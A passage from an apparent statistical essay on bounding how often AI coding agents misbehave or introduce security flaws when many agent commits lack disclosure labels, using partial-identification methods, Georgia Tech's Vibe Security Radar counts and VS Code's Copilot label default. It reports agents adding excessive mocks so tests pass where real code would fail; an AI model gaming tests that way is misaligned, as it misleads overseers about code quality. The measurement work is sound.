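Suppose maintainers removed 30,000 of the 40,000 missing labels by squashing commits, regardless of the quality of the work. The bounds are then 0.6%/0.7 = 0.9% and 10.6%/0.7 = 15.1%, so the range is about 14 percentage points wide instead of 40. The assumption fails if, for instance, squashing is more common in well-run projects where agents make fewer mistakes.

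An earlier analysis of HIV data from Malawi used the fact that infection is permanent, but not the reasons for missing results. It put the infection rate for women in the northern region in 2006 between 4.7% and 23.7%. Jiang and Ding's range was 5.8% to 6.7%, which is 95% narrower. This was their largest reduction in width, and the smallest was 41%.

These gains depend on sorting the reasons correctly. Temporary absence is hard to classify, since some people may have been away because of their illness. Jiang and Ding therefore repeated the analysis for women in 2004, moving one reason at a time into the group they treated as random. Treating only "moved" as random narrowed the bounds noticeably. For agents, a code-hosting site could log whether a signature disappeared because commits were squashed or because someone edited the message.

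### When the disclosure rate is uncertain

So far π has been exactly 60%, but for most agent activity it is known only as a range, if at all. The lowest possible π then determines both worst-case bounds, because less disclosure means both fewer known misbehaviors and more unknown outcomes. With a disclosed rate of 1%, the results are:

| Disclosure rate (π) | Range with no assumptions about q0 | Range if q0 is between q1 and 10 times q1 |
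|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60% | 0.6% to 40.6% | 1% to 4.6% |
| 30% to 90% | 0.3% to 70.3% | 1% to 7.3% |
| 5% to 100% | 0.05% to 95% | 1% to 9.6% |
| Unknown | 0% to 100% | 1% to 10% |

The third row uses the minimum disclosure rate found earlier for pull requests in the median mainstream scientific project. For Claude Code commits, π could be anything above zero, so the last row applies, and a published rate barely constrains the true rate unless one limits q0.

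With such a limit, π matters much less. Learning that π is 60% lowers the upper bound only from 10% to 4.6%, while reducing k from 10 to 3 with π still unknown lowers it to 3%. Evidence on how undisclosed agents behave may therefore be more useful than a better count of them.

### Infection rates under selective testing

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had a similar problem because most people had not been tested. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) bounded the share of people infected in Illinois, New York and Italy. By 24 April 2020, Italy had tested about 2.7% of its population, and 11.8% of the tests were positive. With no assumptions about the other 97.3%, the bounds on Italy's infection rate would have been at least 97 percentage points apart.

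Manski and Molinari made three main assumptions:

1. Positive results are always correct.
2. Between 10% and 40% of the people who tested negative had in fact been infected. The two economists chose this range for illustration, as the tests were known to miss infections but nobody knew how many.
3. Untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people, because tests mostly went to those with symptoms or a known contact.

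Under the first two assumptions, at most 11.8% + 0.4 × 88.2%, or 47.1%, of tested Italians had been infected. Under the third, this is also the upper bound for the whole country. The lower bound assumes that no untested person had been infected and that 10% of the negative results were wrong, which gives 2.7% × (11.8% + 0.1 × 88.2%), or about 0.6%.

For the same date, *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) reports infection rate ranges of 0.4% to 52.5% for Illinois and 1.7% to 61.8% for New York. Manski calls such bounds wide but still informative. For Italy, they imply that between 0.1% and 7.7% of infected people died, whereas 13.4% of confirmed cases had died. The death rate among confirmed cases was therefore higher than the rate among all infected people, whatever the infection rate within the range.

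The third assumption lowers the upper bound on the infection rate, while the corresponding assumption about agents raised the lower bound on the misbehavior rate. The effects differ because the people most likely to be infected were the ones tested, whereas the actions most likely to be misbehavior may be the ones left undisclosed.

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected to the second assumption. If up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, the upper bound can never fall below 40%, even if every test comes back negative. For Italy, the assumption also implies that the tests detected only 25% to 57% of infections among the people who took them, which Stoye considered implausibly low. He assumed instead that tests detected 70% to 95% of those infections. This lowered Italy's upper bound from 47.1% to 11.8%/0.7, or 16.9%, and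 raised the lowest possible death rate from 0.10% to 0.26%. The higher minimum weighed against speculation at the time that COVID-19 was no deadlier than flu, a possibility that Manski and Molinari's range had come close to allowing.

Studies of agents face the same choice when a language model or a human reviewer decides which actions are misbehavior. In the running example, an analyst might allow for mistakes by assuming that up to 5% of the disclosed actions that passed review were misbehavior. This raises the highest possible misbehavior rate among disclosed actions from 1% to almost 6%. Assuming instead that reviewers catch at least half of all misbehavior raises it only to 2%. When misbehavior is rare, it is safer to assume a limit on the share of misbehavior that reviewers miss than on the share of passed actions that are misbehavior.

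Classification errors and missing outcomes each widen the range, and Manski and Molinari show that the two effects are additive. If the disclosed rate could be anywhere from 1% to 2%, the worst-case range for all agent actions is 0.6% to 41.2%. Uncertain classifications account for 0.6 percentage points of that width, and undisclosed actions account for the other 40.

### Sampling error

Bounds estimated from a sample also have sampling error. If the running example's 100,000 actions are a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error is about 0.02 percentage points for the lower bound and 0.16 percentage points for the upper bound.

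Guido Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed how to construct an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. As Jiang and Ding explain, the method moves each bound outward by C standard errors, where C solves

Φ(C + (U − L) / max(σL, σU)) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

L and U are the estimated bounds, σL and σU are their standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the two bounds coincide, C is 1.96. If they are far apart, the true rate can be close to only one of them, so the interval can realistically miss it on only one side, and C falls to 1.645. In the example, the 95% interval is 0.56% to 40.86%, with sampling error adding 0.3 points to the 40-point gap between the estimated bounds.

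Stoye calculates that allowing for sampling error in the COVID data would have changed the bounds by little more than rounding did. Manski and Molinari report no sampling error because their data were complete counts of tests in each place, not samples.

Sampling error matters more once assumptions have narrowed the range. Suppose an analyst knows π is 60% and assumes q0 is between q1 and ten times q1, but has only 600 disclosed actions, six of them misbehavior. The estimated range is still 1% to 4.6%, but the 95% interval is roughly 0.3% to 7.7%. In the Malawi study, using the reasons for missing results reduced the bounds to between 4% and 59% of their earlier width, but reduced the confidence intervals only to between 26% and 72% of theirs.

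Intersecting bounds requires extra care because the analyst must first estimate which platform gives the tightest lower bound and which gives the tightest upper bound. Jiang and Ding show that the analyst can pick the tightest estimated bounds and then apply Imbens and Manski's method, provided that no two candidates for the same bound are nearly tied.

### Whether wide bounds are useful

The statistician William Cochran helped introduce worst-case calculations for survey nonresponse in the 1950s, but he later judged the resulting bounds too wide to be useful. Donald Rubin, who defined "missing at random", took a similar view, according to Jiang and Ding, who agree that the extremes are often unrealistic because they require every missing outcome to be the same.

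Manski replies that a narrower answer is worth little if it depends on assumptions nobody has reason to believe. Under what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. He thinks researchers make strong assumptions partly because their colleagues and the public reward definite answers, and he calls the result "incredible certitude". If credible assumptions leave a wide range, he thinks researchers should report that range.

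A later COVID study, *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, produced much narrower intervals than Manski and Molinari's by assuming more about who got tested. But it warns policymakers that allowing for uncertainty about the model would make the intervals wider.

Cochran's complaint applies especially well to agents, because misbehavior is rare and the worst case requires every undisclosed action to be misbehavior. A range of 0.6% to 40.6% is close to useless as an estimate, but it is worth reporting as a starting point because it lets readers see how much each added assumption narrows the range. In the running example, limiting q0 to ten times q1 lowers the upper bound from 40.6% to 4.6%. Anyone who publishes that lower figure should therefore be ready to defend the factor of ten, and a critic who doubts it can substitute another.

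### Making decisions with a range

Many decisions don't require an exact rate. Suppose a company is about to deploy an agent and expects it to misbehave at the true rate, q. Having a person review an action costs $2, and an unreviewed misbehavior costs $50 on average. Assume for simplicity that review prevents any harm. Review is then worthwhile if q is above 4%. If the company knew only that q was between 5% and 40%, it could decide to review everything.

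The range of 1% to 4.6% includes the 4% threshold, so the best choice is uncertain. Without review, the expected cost per action is between $0.50 and $2.30. Someone willing to assign probabilities to the values in the range could choose the option with the lower expected cost. For people who have no good basis for such probabilities, Manski discusses two other rules:

- **Maximin** picks the option with the best worst case. Review never costs more than $2 and the alternative may cost $2.30, so the company reviews everything.
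- **Minimax regret** looks at how much worse each option could be than the best choice for the same value of q. Review could waste $1.50 per action, if q is 1%. Going without could waste only $0.30, if q is 4.6%. The company therefore reviews nothing.

Manski favors minimax regret. Under this rule, if the company can review some actions and not others, it would review a share of 0.30/(0.30 + 1.50), or one in six. It would then waste at most $0.25 per action, whichever end of the range is right.

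The answer depends heavily on the assumed limit on q0. Without that limit, the true misbehavior rate could be anywhere from 1% to 40.6%, and a company that reviewed no actions could waste up to $18.30 per action. Under minimax regret, the company would then review about 92% of actions.

Dividing actions between the two options also produces information. For COVID policy, Manski recommended "adaptive diversification", in which different places try different policies and governments adjust the mix as they learn from the results. If the company picks the actions to review at random, it will soon have a direct estimate of its own agent's misbehavior rate and can adjust the share it reviews.

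## When the fault is visible but the AI involvement is not

The worst-case bounds are often needlessly pessimistic for public code, where flaws are visible even if their authorship is in doubt. Hidden agents can't have caused more flaws than the unlabeled code contains, so when flaws are rare, counting them greatly lowers the upper bound.

### Bounds on a mixture

Suppose a set of public projects receives 100,000 changes. Of these, 5,000 are labeled as written by AI agents, and 50 of those (1%) contain a fault. The other 95,000 have no label, and 950 of them (also 1%) contain a fault. Agents also wrote 5,000 of the unlabeled changes, but nobody knows which ones.

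| | Changes | Fewest possible faults | Most possible faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled agent work | 5,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Hidden agent work | 5,000 | 0 | 950 |
| All agent work | 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

The agents' fault rate is between 0.5% and 10%. It is 0.5% if humans caused all 950 faults in unlabeled changes, and 10% if hidden agents caused them all. If faults in unlabeled changes were invisible, all 5,000 changes by hidden agents could be faulty, and the upper bound would be 5,050 out of 10,000, or 50.5%.

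The general formula comes from Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, a working paper that preceded their article *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). They consider a dataset in which some records come from the wrong population. The analyst can't tell which, but knows that their share is at most λ. If a share Q of all the records has some property, then the share P among the right records satisfies

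(Q − λ)/(1 − λ) ≤ P ≤ Q/(1 − λ)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. For the unlabeled changes, the right records are the hidden agent work and the wrong ones are the human work, so λ is 90,000/95,000. With Q = 1%, the hidden agents' fault rate is between 0% and 19%. Averaging this with the labeled work's 1% gives the same 0.5% and 10% as before.

Horowitz and Manski prove that these bounds are as narrow as the information allows. They quote a textbook estimate that 1–10% of routine data are gross errors, and with so few wrong records the bounds would be close together. Here humans made almost 95% of the unlabeled changes, and these are the "wrong" records for estimating the hidden agents' rate, so the bounds on that rate are far apart. Because humans made most of the unlabeled changes, their fault rate must be between 0% and about 1.1%.

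Let d again be the labeled share of all changes and a the agents' share, and let F be the fault rate across all changes. As long as there are more hidden agent changes than unlabeled faults, and more human changes too, the bounds on the agents' rate are

d q1/a ≤ q ≤ F/a

The upper bound is simply all known faults divided by all agent work. It falls as the amount of hidden work grows, because the same faults are spread over more changes:

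| Hidden agent changes | Agent fault rate if faults are visible | Agent fault rate if unlabeled faults are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% to 16.7% | 0.8% to 17.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% to 10% | 0.5% to 50.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.2% to 4% | 0.2% to 80.2% |
| 45,000 | 0.1% to 2% | 0.1% to 90.1% |

If the amount of hidden work is completely unknown, the range is 0.05% to 16.8%, compared with 0.05% to 95% when the faults are invisible. The rate reaches 16.8% if agents wrote exactly 950 of the unlabeled changes and all 950 were faulty. Evidence that agents wrote at least 20,000 unlabeled changes would lower the upper bound to 4%, even though it would mean far more agent work is hidden than anyone had assumed.

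This method helps much less with common faults. Liu and colleagues' automatic checkers found at least one new issue in 9.1% of AI-labeled commits. If unlabeled changes had issues that often, about 8,600 of them would be faulty. All 5,000 hidden agent changes could be among those, so counting the faulty changes would not lower the upper bound.

An assumption about how agents compare with humans narrows the range further. *Identification of Expected Outcomes in a Data Error Mixing Model* derives bounds for a mixture of two groups whose averages differ by a known or limited factor. In the example, the assumption could be that hidden agent changes are one to five times as likely to be faulty as human ones. At a factor of five, about 206 of the 950 unlabeled faults are by agents and 744 by humans, and the rate for all agent work is 2.6%. At a factor of one, the rate is 1%, so the range is 1% to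 2.6% instead of 0.5% to 10%.

The calculations so far assume that the fault records are correct, but a change with an undiscovered security flaw is wrongly recorded as fault-free. For records that may be wrong about the fault itself, Horowitz and Manski give a second formula, in which the true share lies between Q − λ and Q + λ. If up to 0.5% of the 100,000 changes have the wrong verdict, there could be 1,500 faults in total, and the agents' fault rate could be anywhere from 0% to 15%.

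### Food stamps and child health

*Identifying the Effects of SNAP (Food Stamps) on Child Health Outcomes* (Kreider, Pepper and colleagues, 2012) developed a fuller method for data of this type. It used a US survey of 4,418 children from households with incomes low enough to qualify for food stamps. The survey recorded health outcomes for every child, but many families that receive food stamps don't report receiving them. When other researchers matched a different survey to official records, 12% of the answers wrongly omitted food stamps and only 0.3% wrongly claimed them.

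Among children whose families reported receiving food stamps, 45.0% were food-insecure, compared with 35.7% of the other children. A child was counted as food-insecure if the household reported at least three of 18 signs of difficulty getting enough food. Kreider and colleagues used the program's own caseload to limit how many of the other children could be recipients whose families had not reported it. According to the caseload, about 11 million of 22 million eligible children, or 50%, received food stamps, compared with 45.6% in the survey. If no family falsely claimed to receive food stamps, the unreported recipients were 4.4% of eligible children.

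The method for code changes gives the possible rates of food insecurity in each group. The last row uses a participation rate of 70%, which an estimate from another survey suggested:

| True share receiving food stamps | Food-insecure recipients | Food-insecure nonrecipients | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45.6% | 45.0% | 35.7% | 9.3 |
| 50% | 41.0% to 49.8% | 30.0% to 38.8% | 2.2 to 19.8 |
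| 70% | 29.3% to 57.1% | 0% to 64.7% | −35 to 57 |

If hidden recipients make up 4.4% of the children, the true gap could be as small as a quarter of the reported gap or as large as twice the reported gap. At 70%, even the direction of the gap is unknown.

Kreider and colleagues asked the harder question of how much food insecurity would change if every eligible child received food stamps rather than none. With true participation at 50% and no other assumptions, the change could be anywhere from a fall of 90 percentage points to a rise of 90. Ruling out false claims narrowed the range to between −48.9 and +59.9. They then assumed that families who enroll would be at least as badly off as other eligible families, with or without the program, which lowered the upper bound to +19.8. Also assuming that food insecurity does not rise with income lowered it to −2.7, which would mean that food stamps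 reduce food insecurity. But sampling error left room for a small increase, and the upper bound rose to zero if true participation was 52%.

Knowing the total number of recipients was also not enough. If true participation equaled the reported 45.6%, with false claims and omissions canceling out, the range with no further assumptions widened from 100 points to 180. Similarly, an accurate estimate of how many commits agents wrote would leave much of the uncertainty if the labels on individual commits were unreliable.

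The closest equivalent of the caseload would be a vendor's own count of its agent's commits, signed or not. Assuming no false claims would mean assuming that no human work carries an agent's label. That is roughly true, although in the check of 325 pull requests attributed to agents, a human had written the substantive code in 6.2%.

Wide bounds can also expose a bad estimate. Kreider and colleagues tried a conventional method that relies on differences between states' program rules, using data from a second survey. One version gave an estimated reduction in food insecurity of 62 percentage points. The worst-case bounds for that survey allow a reduction of at most 40 points, so at least one of the method's assumptions had to be false.

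### How the Vibe Security Radar traces a flaw

Georgia Tech's tracker, Vibe Security Radar, works backward from the repair of a published flaw to the commit that introduced it, and checks that commit for an AI tool's signature. According to the tracker's account of its method, the software searches GitHub for the advisory's number if the public databases don't link to a repair. A language model then reads the repair to identify the flaw and the relevant files. A standard tool, "git blame", finds the commit that last modified the lines the repair changed. If that commit carries the signature of any of 40 AI tools, a language model judges whether it introduced the flaw.

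According to the project's public code page, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, the software also splits squashed commits back into their original parts, which recovers some signatures that would otherwise be lost. A language model first screens the cases with a precision of about 80%, and an AI agent then investigates the remaining ones in more depth.

The same page calls the resulting numbers "a strict lower bound", which assumes that wrong attributions are rarer than missed cases. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, notes that git blame is known to pick the wrong commit when a change only reformats code or mixes unrelated edits. If an agent reformatted a file containing a human's flaw, the agent's commit could look like the origin. A human who reformatted an agent's flawed code would hide the agent's role in the same way. The final check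 by a language model should remove many false attributions, but it can't recover an agent's signature from a commit that git blame never reached.

The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reported a count of 74 cases as of 20 March 2026. By 24 March, the dashboard of Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78, with 43 rated high or critical. March had 35 cases by the 20th, already more than double February's 15. Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35, GitHub Copilot for four, Devin for two, and Aether and Cursor for one each.

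### Testing the five-to-tenfold estimate

Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, which Infosecurity Magazine gives as roughly 400 to 700 cases. This implies that only 10–20% of the flaws agents introduced carry a signature. The evidence cited for the estimate comes from projects such as OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and about 20 confirmed AI cases.

For OpenClaw alone, the multiplier could be from 1, if agents caused only the confirmed flaws, to about 15, if they caused all 300 flaws. A multiplier of five to ten would mean they caused 100 to 200. That range is believable for a project that relies heavily on vibe coding, but it is a judgment about OpenClaw, not a measurement.

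Applying it to other projects is harder to justify. OpenClaw came up as an example because its developers had removed most traces of AI, so its multiplier is probably higher than average. It also makes up a large part of the count. Five of the ten recent entries on the dashboard concern OpenClaw, and if its 20 or so confirmed cases are all among the 74, then about 54 come from everywhere else. The overall multiplier depends on both groups:

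| OpenClaw flaws caused by agents | True cases per confirmed case elsewhere | Total | Overall multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 204 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 1 | 354 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3 | 462 | 6.2 |
| 300 | 8 | 732 | 9.9 |

Even if agents caused all 300 of OpenClaw's flaws, that project alone could not raise the overall multiplier to five. A multiplier of ten requires about eight true cases for each confirmed case in other projects, and OpenClaw provides no evidence about those projects.

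Zhao also told The Register that Claude Code appears in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub. If AI were nevertheless responsible for only 74 of about 50,000 public flaws (0.15%), its code would be "orders of magnitude safer than human-written code", which Zhao does not find credible. The 4% share of commits is about 27 times the 0.15% share of flaws.

Much of that difference comes from advisories with no fix to trace, not from missing signatures. The dashboard reports 46,831 scanned advisories, and only 24% of them had a fix. The other 76% could not have produced a confirmed case even if an agent had signed the faulty commit. The 78 cases are therefore 0.7% of about 11,200 traceable advisories, which reduces the factor of 27 to about six.

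A factor of six falls within Zhao's range, but it depends on two further assumptions. The first is that agents' commits introduce flaws as often as everyone else's, which the count was meant to help test. The second is that agents already made 4% of commits when the flaws were introduced. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Zhao as giving the 4% figure for a single recent month, but a flaw published in 2026 may be many years old. If agents made only 1% of commits when these flaws were introduced, we would expect about 112 cases at equal fault rates, or 1.4 times the number confirmed.

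Missing fixes are a second gap, in addition to missing signatures. If signed AI flaws were as common among the untraceable advisories as among the traceable ones, there would be 78/0.24, or 325, in total. Multiplying by five to ten to account for missing signatures would give 1,625 to 3,250. But many advisories lack a public fix because the software is closed-source, so this larger estimate would not describe open-source software, as Zhao's does. Some untraceable flaws probably also predate coding agents.

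The true number of AI-caused flaws is very likely higher than 78, because the tracker misses whole categories of them. The evidence supports tripling that count about as well as it supports multiplying it by eight.

### From a count of flaws to a rate

The number that the tracker reports is a product of several quantities:

count = agent changes × flaws per change × share found and published × share with a traceable fix × share signed × share correctly traced

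Only the second factor describes how agents behave. The tracker's monthly figures are also grouped by the date a flaw became public, so a flaw that an agent introduced in November may count toward March.

The share of flaws that people find and publish has been changing quickly. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes growth in CVEs, the catalog entries for publicly known flaws, partly to organizations clearing backlogs and to scrutiny of open-source projects that few people had examined before. People have since begun using AI to find flaws too. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that 21 organizations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The surge began in April, after the tracker's 78 cases. A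 count for June would probably be higher than one for March even if agents had introduced no new flaws.

The tracker's data allow only a rough estimate of the rate. The mixture bounds imply that agents caused between 78 and 11,200 of the traceable flaws. Zhao told The Register that Claude Code had made more than 15 million commits on GitHub. If agents of every kind, signed or unsigned, made 15 million commits in total, the rate is between 5 and 750 flaws per million commits. If they made 100 million, it is between 0.8 and 112. Both ranges leave out undiscovered flaws, which may be most of the flaws in agent-written code because that code is so new.

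The wide range comes mainly from the 11,200 traceable flaws, most of which are probably human work. Dating the commits that introduced these flaws would help narrow the range, because agents can't have caused flaws introduced before agents existed. The tracker already identifies those commits to check for signatures. If only 2,000 of the flaws were introduced after people began using coding agents, the upper bounds would fall from 750 and 112 to about 133 and 20 per million commits.

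### Hidden agents in the human comparison group

The same reasoning shows how much hidden agent work can distort a "human" comparison group. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* compares how often agents and an unlabeled group add mocks, which replace real parts of a program to make tests easier to write. A test that relies too much on mocks can pass when the real program would fail. Agents added mocks in 3,934 of 11,035 commits that changed tests (36%), and the unlabeled group did so in 40,966 of 158,326 (26%).

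Suppose that agents secretly wrote a fifth of the unlabeled test commits and added mocks just as often as in their labeled work. The human figure would then be

(26% − 0.2 × 36%) / 0.8 = 23.5%

and the gap would be 12.5 percentage points instead of 10. In general, if a share s of the comparison group is hidden agent work of the same kind as the labeled work, the observed gap is (1 − s) times the true one. With half the group hidden, the human figure would be 16% and the gap 20 points. The share could not exceed about 72%, because the human figure would then have to be negative.

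The study gives some reason to think s is above zero. It selected 2,168 repositories that contained files for configuring an agent, but found signed agent commits in only 1,219. Every commit in the other 949 went into the unlabeled group. The researchers checked 500 of the commits they had classified as agent work and found that all 500 were classified correctly, but this check could not detect agent commits they had missed.

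Logs of agent sessions provide similar evidence. *Between the Commits* examined 205 repositories with recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, and 117 of them (57.1%) had no AI-authored commits. Not every session leads to a commit, and the typical repository had only eight recorded sessions, so this doesn't give a value for s. But a study that relied on authorship in the commit history would classify all the work in those 117 repositories as human.

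If hidden agents may behave differently from labeled ones, the mocking data don't show whether humans or agents use mocks more often. If agents wrote a fifth of the unlabeled test commits, the share of human test commits that add mocks could be anywhere from 7% to 32%, and the share for all agent test commits, labeled and hidden, could be anywhere from 9% to 83%. The two shares are equal if hidden agents add mocks in about 23% of their test commits. Below that rate, humans use mocks more often than agents, and the published comparison has the wrong sign. The rate might well be that low if careful developers rewrite an agent's tests before committing them by hand.

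In the study's comparisons within repositories, the unlabeled group can also contain hidden agent work. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for the unlabeled group, a difference the study calls negligible. In those with at least 50 agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%. Hidden agent work could explain why the unlabeled median is higher where agents are more active, but so could a tendency for projects that use many mocks to adopt agents more heavily.

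## Selection models, instruments and sensitivity analysis

Bounds do not explain why deployers disclose some actions and conceal others. A selection model uses one equation for that decision and another for misbehavior, and yields a single estimate of the true rate instead of a range. However, it requires assumptions that researchers often cannot check using the disclosed records.

### Heckman's two equations

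The best-known selection model comes from *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979), which applied it to women's labor supply. Surveys record wages only for women who have jobs, and women without jobs might earn more or less than these women if they worked.

For agents, the model needs an outcome measured as a number, such as a score for how serious an action's faults are:

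disclosed if Zγ + u > 0

Y = Xβ + ε

Z and X are recorded characteristics of the action, and γ and β are their weights. The errors u and ε stand for everything else that affects disclosure and the outcome, respectively. Heckman's model assumes that u and ε are jointly normal, with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation τ. If developers tend to hide bad work for reasons that aren't recorded, τ is negative.

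The average outcome among disclosed actions, adapting the formula in Method Atlas' *Heckman selection model*, is

E[Y | X, Z, D = 1] = Xβ + τσ × φ(Zγ)/Φ(Zγ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area under it to the left. The last term is the error from looking only at disclosed actions. The ratio φ/Φ, known as the inverse Mills ratio, is 0.64 for an action with a 60% chance of disclosure and 0.20 for one with a 90% chance. If σ is 10 points and τ is −0.5, disclosed actions score 3.2 points too low on average in the 60% case and 1.0 point too low in the 90% case.

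An analyst can correct for selective disclosure in two steps. The first is to fit a probit model, in which the probability of disclosure is Φ(Zγ), and use it to calculate the inverse Mills ratio for each action. The second is to run a regression on the disclosed actions with the ratio as an extra variable. The ratio's coefficient estimates τσ. Fitting the probit model also requires the characteristics of undisclosed actions, so the method doesn't work if nobody knows which actions those are.

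The regression also has to separate the correction from the ordinary effects of X. This is easiest if Z contains a variable that affects disclosure but not the outcome. Without one, the separation depends on the ratio being nonlinear in Zγ, and its curvature is slight. As Zγ rises from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, the ratio falls from 1.14 to 0.80 to 0.51. If a developer's experience affects both disclosure and the quality of the work, the data can barely distinguish its direct effect from the correction, and the estimate depends on curvature that comes from assuming normal errors.

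### The two-probit version

Misbehavior is usually a yes-or-no outcome, so the outcome equation becomes a probit model too. Leaving out recorded characteristics, an action is disclosed if a + u > 0 and is misbehavior if b + ε > 0, with both standard deviations set to 1. The share of all actions that are disclosed misbehaviors is then

π q1 = Φ₂(a, b; τ)

where Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation τ fall below a and b.

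In the running example, the disclosure rate of 60% sets a at 0.25. That leaves one equation, Φ₂(0.25, b; τ) = 0.006, for two unknowns. Any correlation strictly between −1 and 1 fits the records perfectly, but the true rate changes with it:

| Correlation of the errors (τ) | True rate (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1.0% |
| −0.2 | 1.5% |
| −0.4 | 2.6% |
| −0.6 | 5.1% |

Once an analyst adds characteristics that predict disclosure, software will report one value of τ as the best fit. If none of those characteristics affects disclosure without also affecting misbehavior, that value comes largely from the assumed distribution of the errors. *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2016) notes that Heckman's model is generally not identified without the assumption of normal errors, and that estimates may be sensitive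 to that assumption.

### A changed default as an instrument

A change in a tool's default setting can reveal something about concealed work without any assumption about normal errors. Suppose a vendor switches the AI label from off to on, and that agents carry out 100,000 actions in the month before the change and 100,000 in the month after:

| | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed actions | 30,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
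| Misbehaviors among them | 300 | 960 | 660 |
| Misbehavior rate | 1% | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The new default brought 30,000 more actions into view, and 660 more misbehaviors with them. The newly disclosed activity therefore misbehaves at a rate of 660/30,000, or 2.2%. Writing π and q1 for the period before the change and π′ and q1′ for the period after it,

rate among newly disclosed actions = (π′ q1′ − π q1)/(π′ − π)

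The default is an instrument, something that changes whether activity is disclosed without changing misbehavior. Sun and colleagues point out that an instrument also makes the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption testable. Here, if disclosure were unrelated to misbehavior, the misbehavior rate in disclosed activity would have stayed at 1% when the default changed.

The calculation depends on agents behaving the same way in both months. If a bad update had raised every agent's misbehavior rate from 1% to 1.6%, the table would look identical, and the newly disclosed actions would be no worse than the others. The mix of users and tasks also has to stay the same, and the new default must not cause anyone who labeled their work under the old one to stop. The label itself must not affect how faults are found, for example by making reviewers look harder.

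The totals matter because agent use is growing. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues used to test their detectors, the share of commits with a Claude Code signature rose from 0.3% in mid-2025 to 10.8% in August 2026, an average increase of about 30% a month. More frequent signing may explain some of that rise. If agent activity in the example grew by 20% between the two months, 36,000 of the 60,000 disclosed actions would have been labeled anyway, and 360 of those would be misbehaviors. The other 24,000 would include 600 misbehaviors, a rate of 2.5% instead of 2.2%.

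A default that few people notice gives an imprecise estimate even if it meets every condition. With the numbers in the table, sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points in either direction. If the change had raised disclosure from 30% to only 33%, the 3,000 newly disclosed actions would contain about 66 misbehaviors, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.5% to 3.9%.

### The work that stays undisclosed

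The new default provides no data on the 40,000 actions that remain unlabeled. Their deployers may have turned the label off deliberately, so they could differ from deployers who accept the default. Without further assumptions, the true misbehavior rate is between 0.96% and 40.96%. If misbehavior is at least as common among the unlabeled actions as among the newly disclosed ones, the true rate is at least 1.8%.

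Sun and colleagues explain why a yes-or-no instrument alone can't identify the rate of a yes-or-no outcome. For AI agents, there are six unknowns: the true misbehavior rate, the share of actions under the new default, and four probabilities of disclosure, one for each combination of default and outcome. The records provide only five independent numbers, so a further restriction is needed, and several are available.

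An analyst could rank all actions by how readily their deployers disclose them and assume that the misbehavior rate rises in a straight line along that ranking. The two-probit model uses a particular curve instead. Sun and colleagues offer a third option, assuming no interaction between the default and the outcome, so that the new default multiplies the odds of disclosure by the same factor for misbehaviors as for other actions. They credit Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Kathleen Wirth with an earlier method that similarly restricts the relationship between disclosure and outcome.

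Applied to the default change, these restrictions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Rate among the 40,000 unlabeled actions | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0.96% to 40.96% |
| Straight line | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| Normal errors (τ = −0.31) | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Same change in odds for both outcomes (3.6 times) | 11.9% | 5.7% |

All the models in the table reproduce the observed rates of 1% and 1.6% exactly. The estimate of 2.2% for the newly disclosed actions is the same under every model, so it is much better supported than any estimate of the true rate. A second default change that reached some of the remaining 40,000 would help choose between the models.

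### Visual Studio Code's Copilot label

Microsoft changed a default of this kind in 2026. According to It's FOSS's *Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*, version 1.110 of Visual Studio Code introduced a setting in March that adds "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits containing AI-generated code. The setting was off by default until a change merged on April 16 turned it on, without a release note. heise online's *WTF* found the setting enabled in version 1.118. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119 after users complained. GitHub's list of releases up to May 6 includes 1.119, so the new default lasted about three weeks at most.

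In some ways this is a promising natural experiment. Users didn't ask for the change, and many didn't know about it, so they had little reason to change how they used the agent. The default also went from off to on and back to off. If the rate of faults in labeled commits rose at the first switch and fell at the second, a steady trend in agent quality could not explain both changes.

But the label was unreliable while the default was on. Users told Microsoft that it appeared on commits they had written without Copilot, in some cases with Copilot's chat features switched off. Suppose that 10,000 of the 30,000 newly labeled actions in the earlier example were human work. The agents' error rate in the other 20,000 would be 2.9% if humans made the same kind of error 0.8% of the time, and 1.8% if humans made it 3% of the time. The default that heise online found, "chatAndAgent", also covers code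 from chat, which may not involve an agent.

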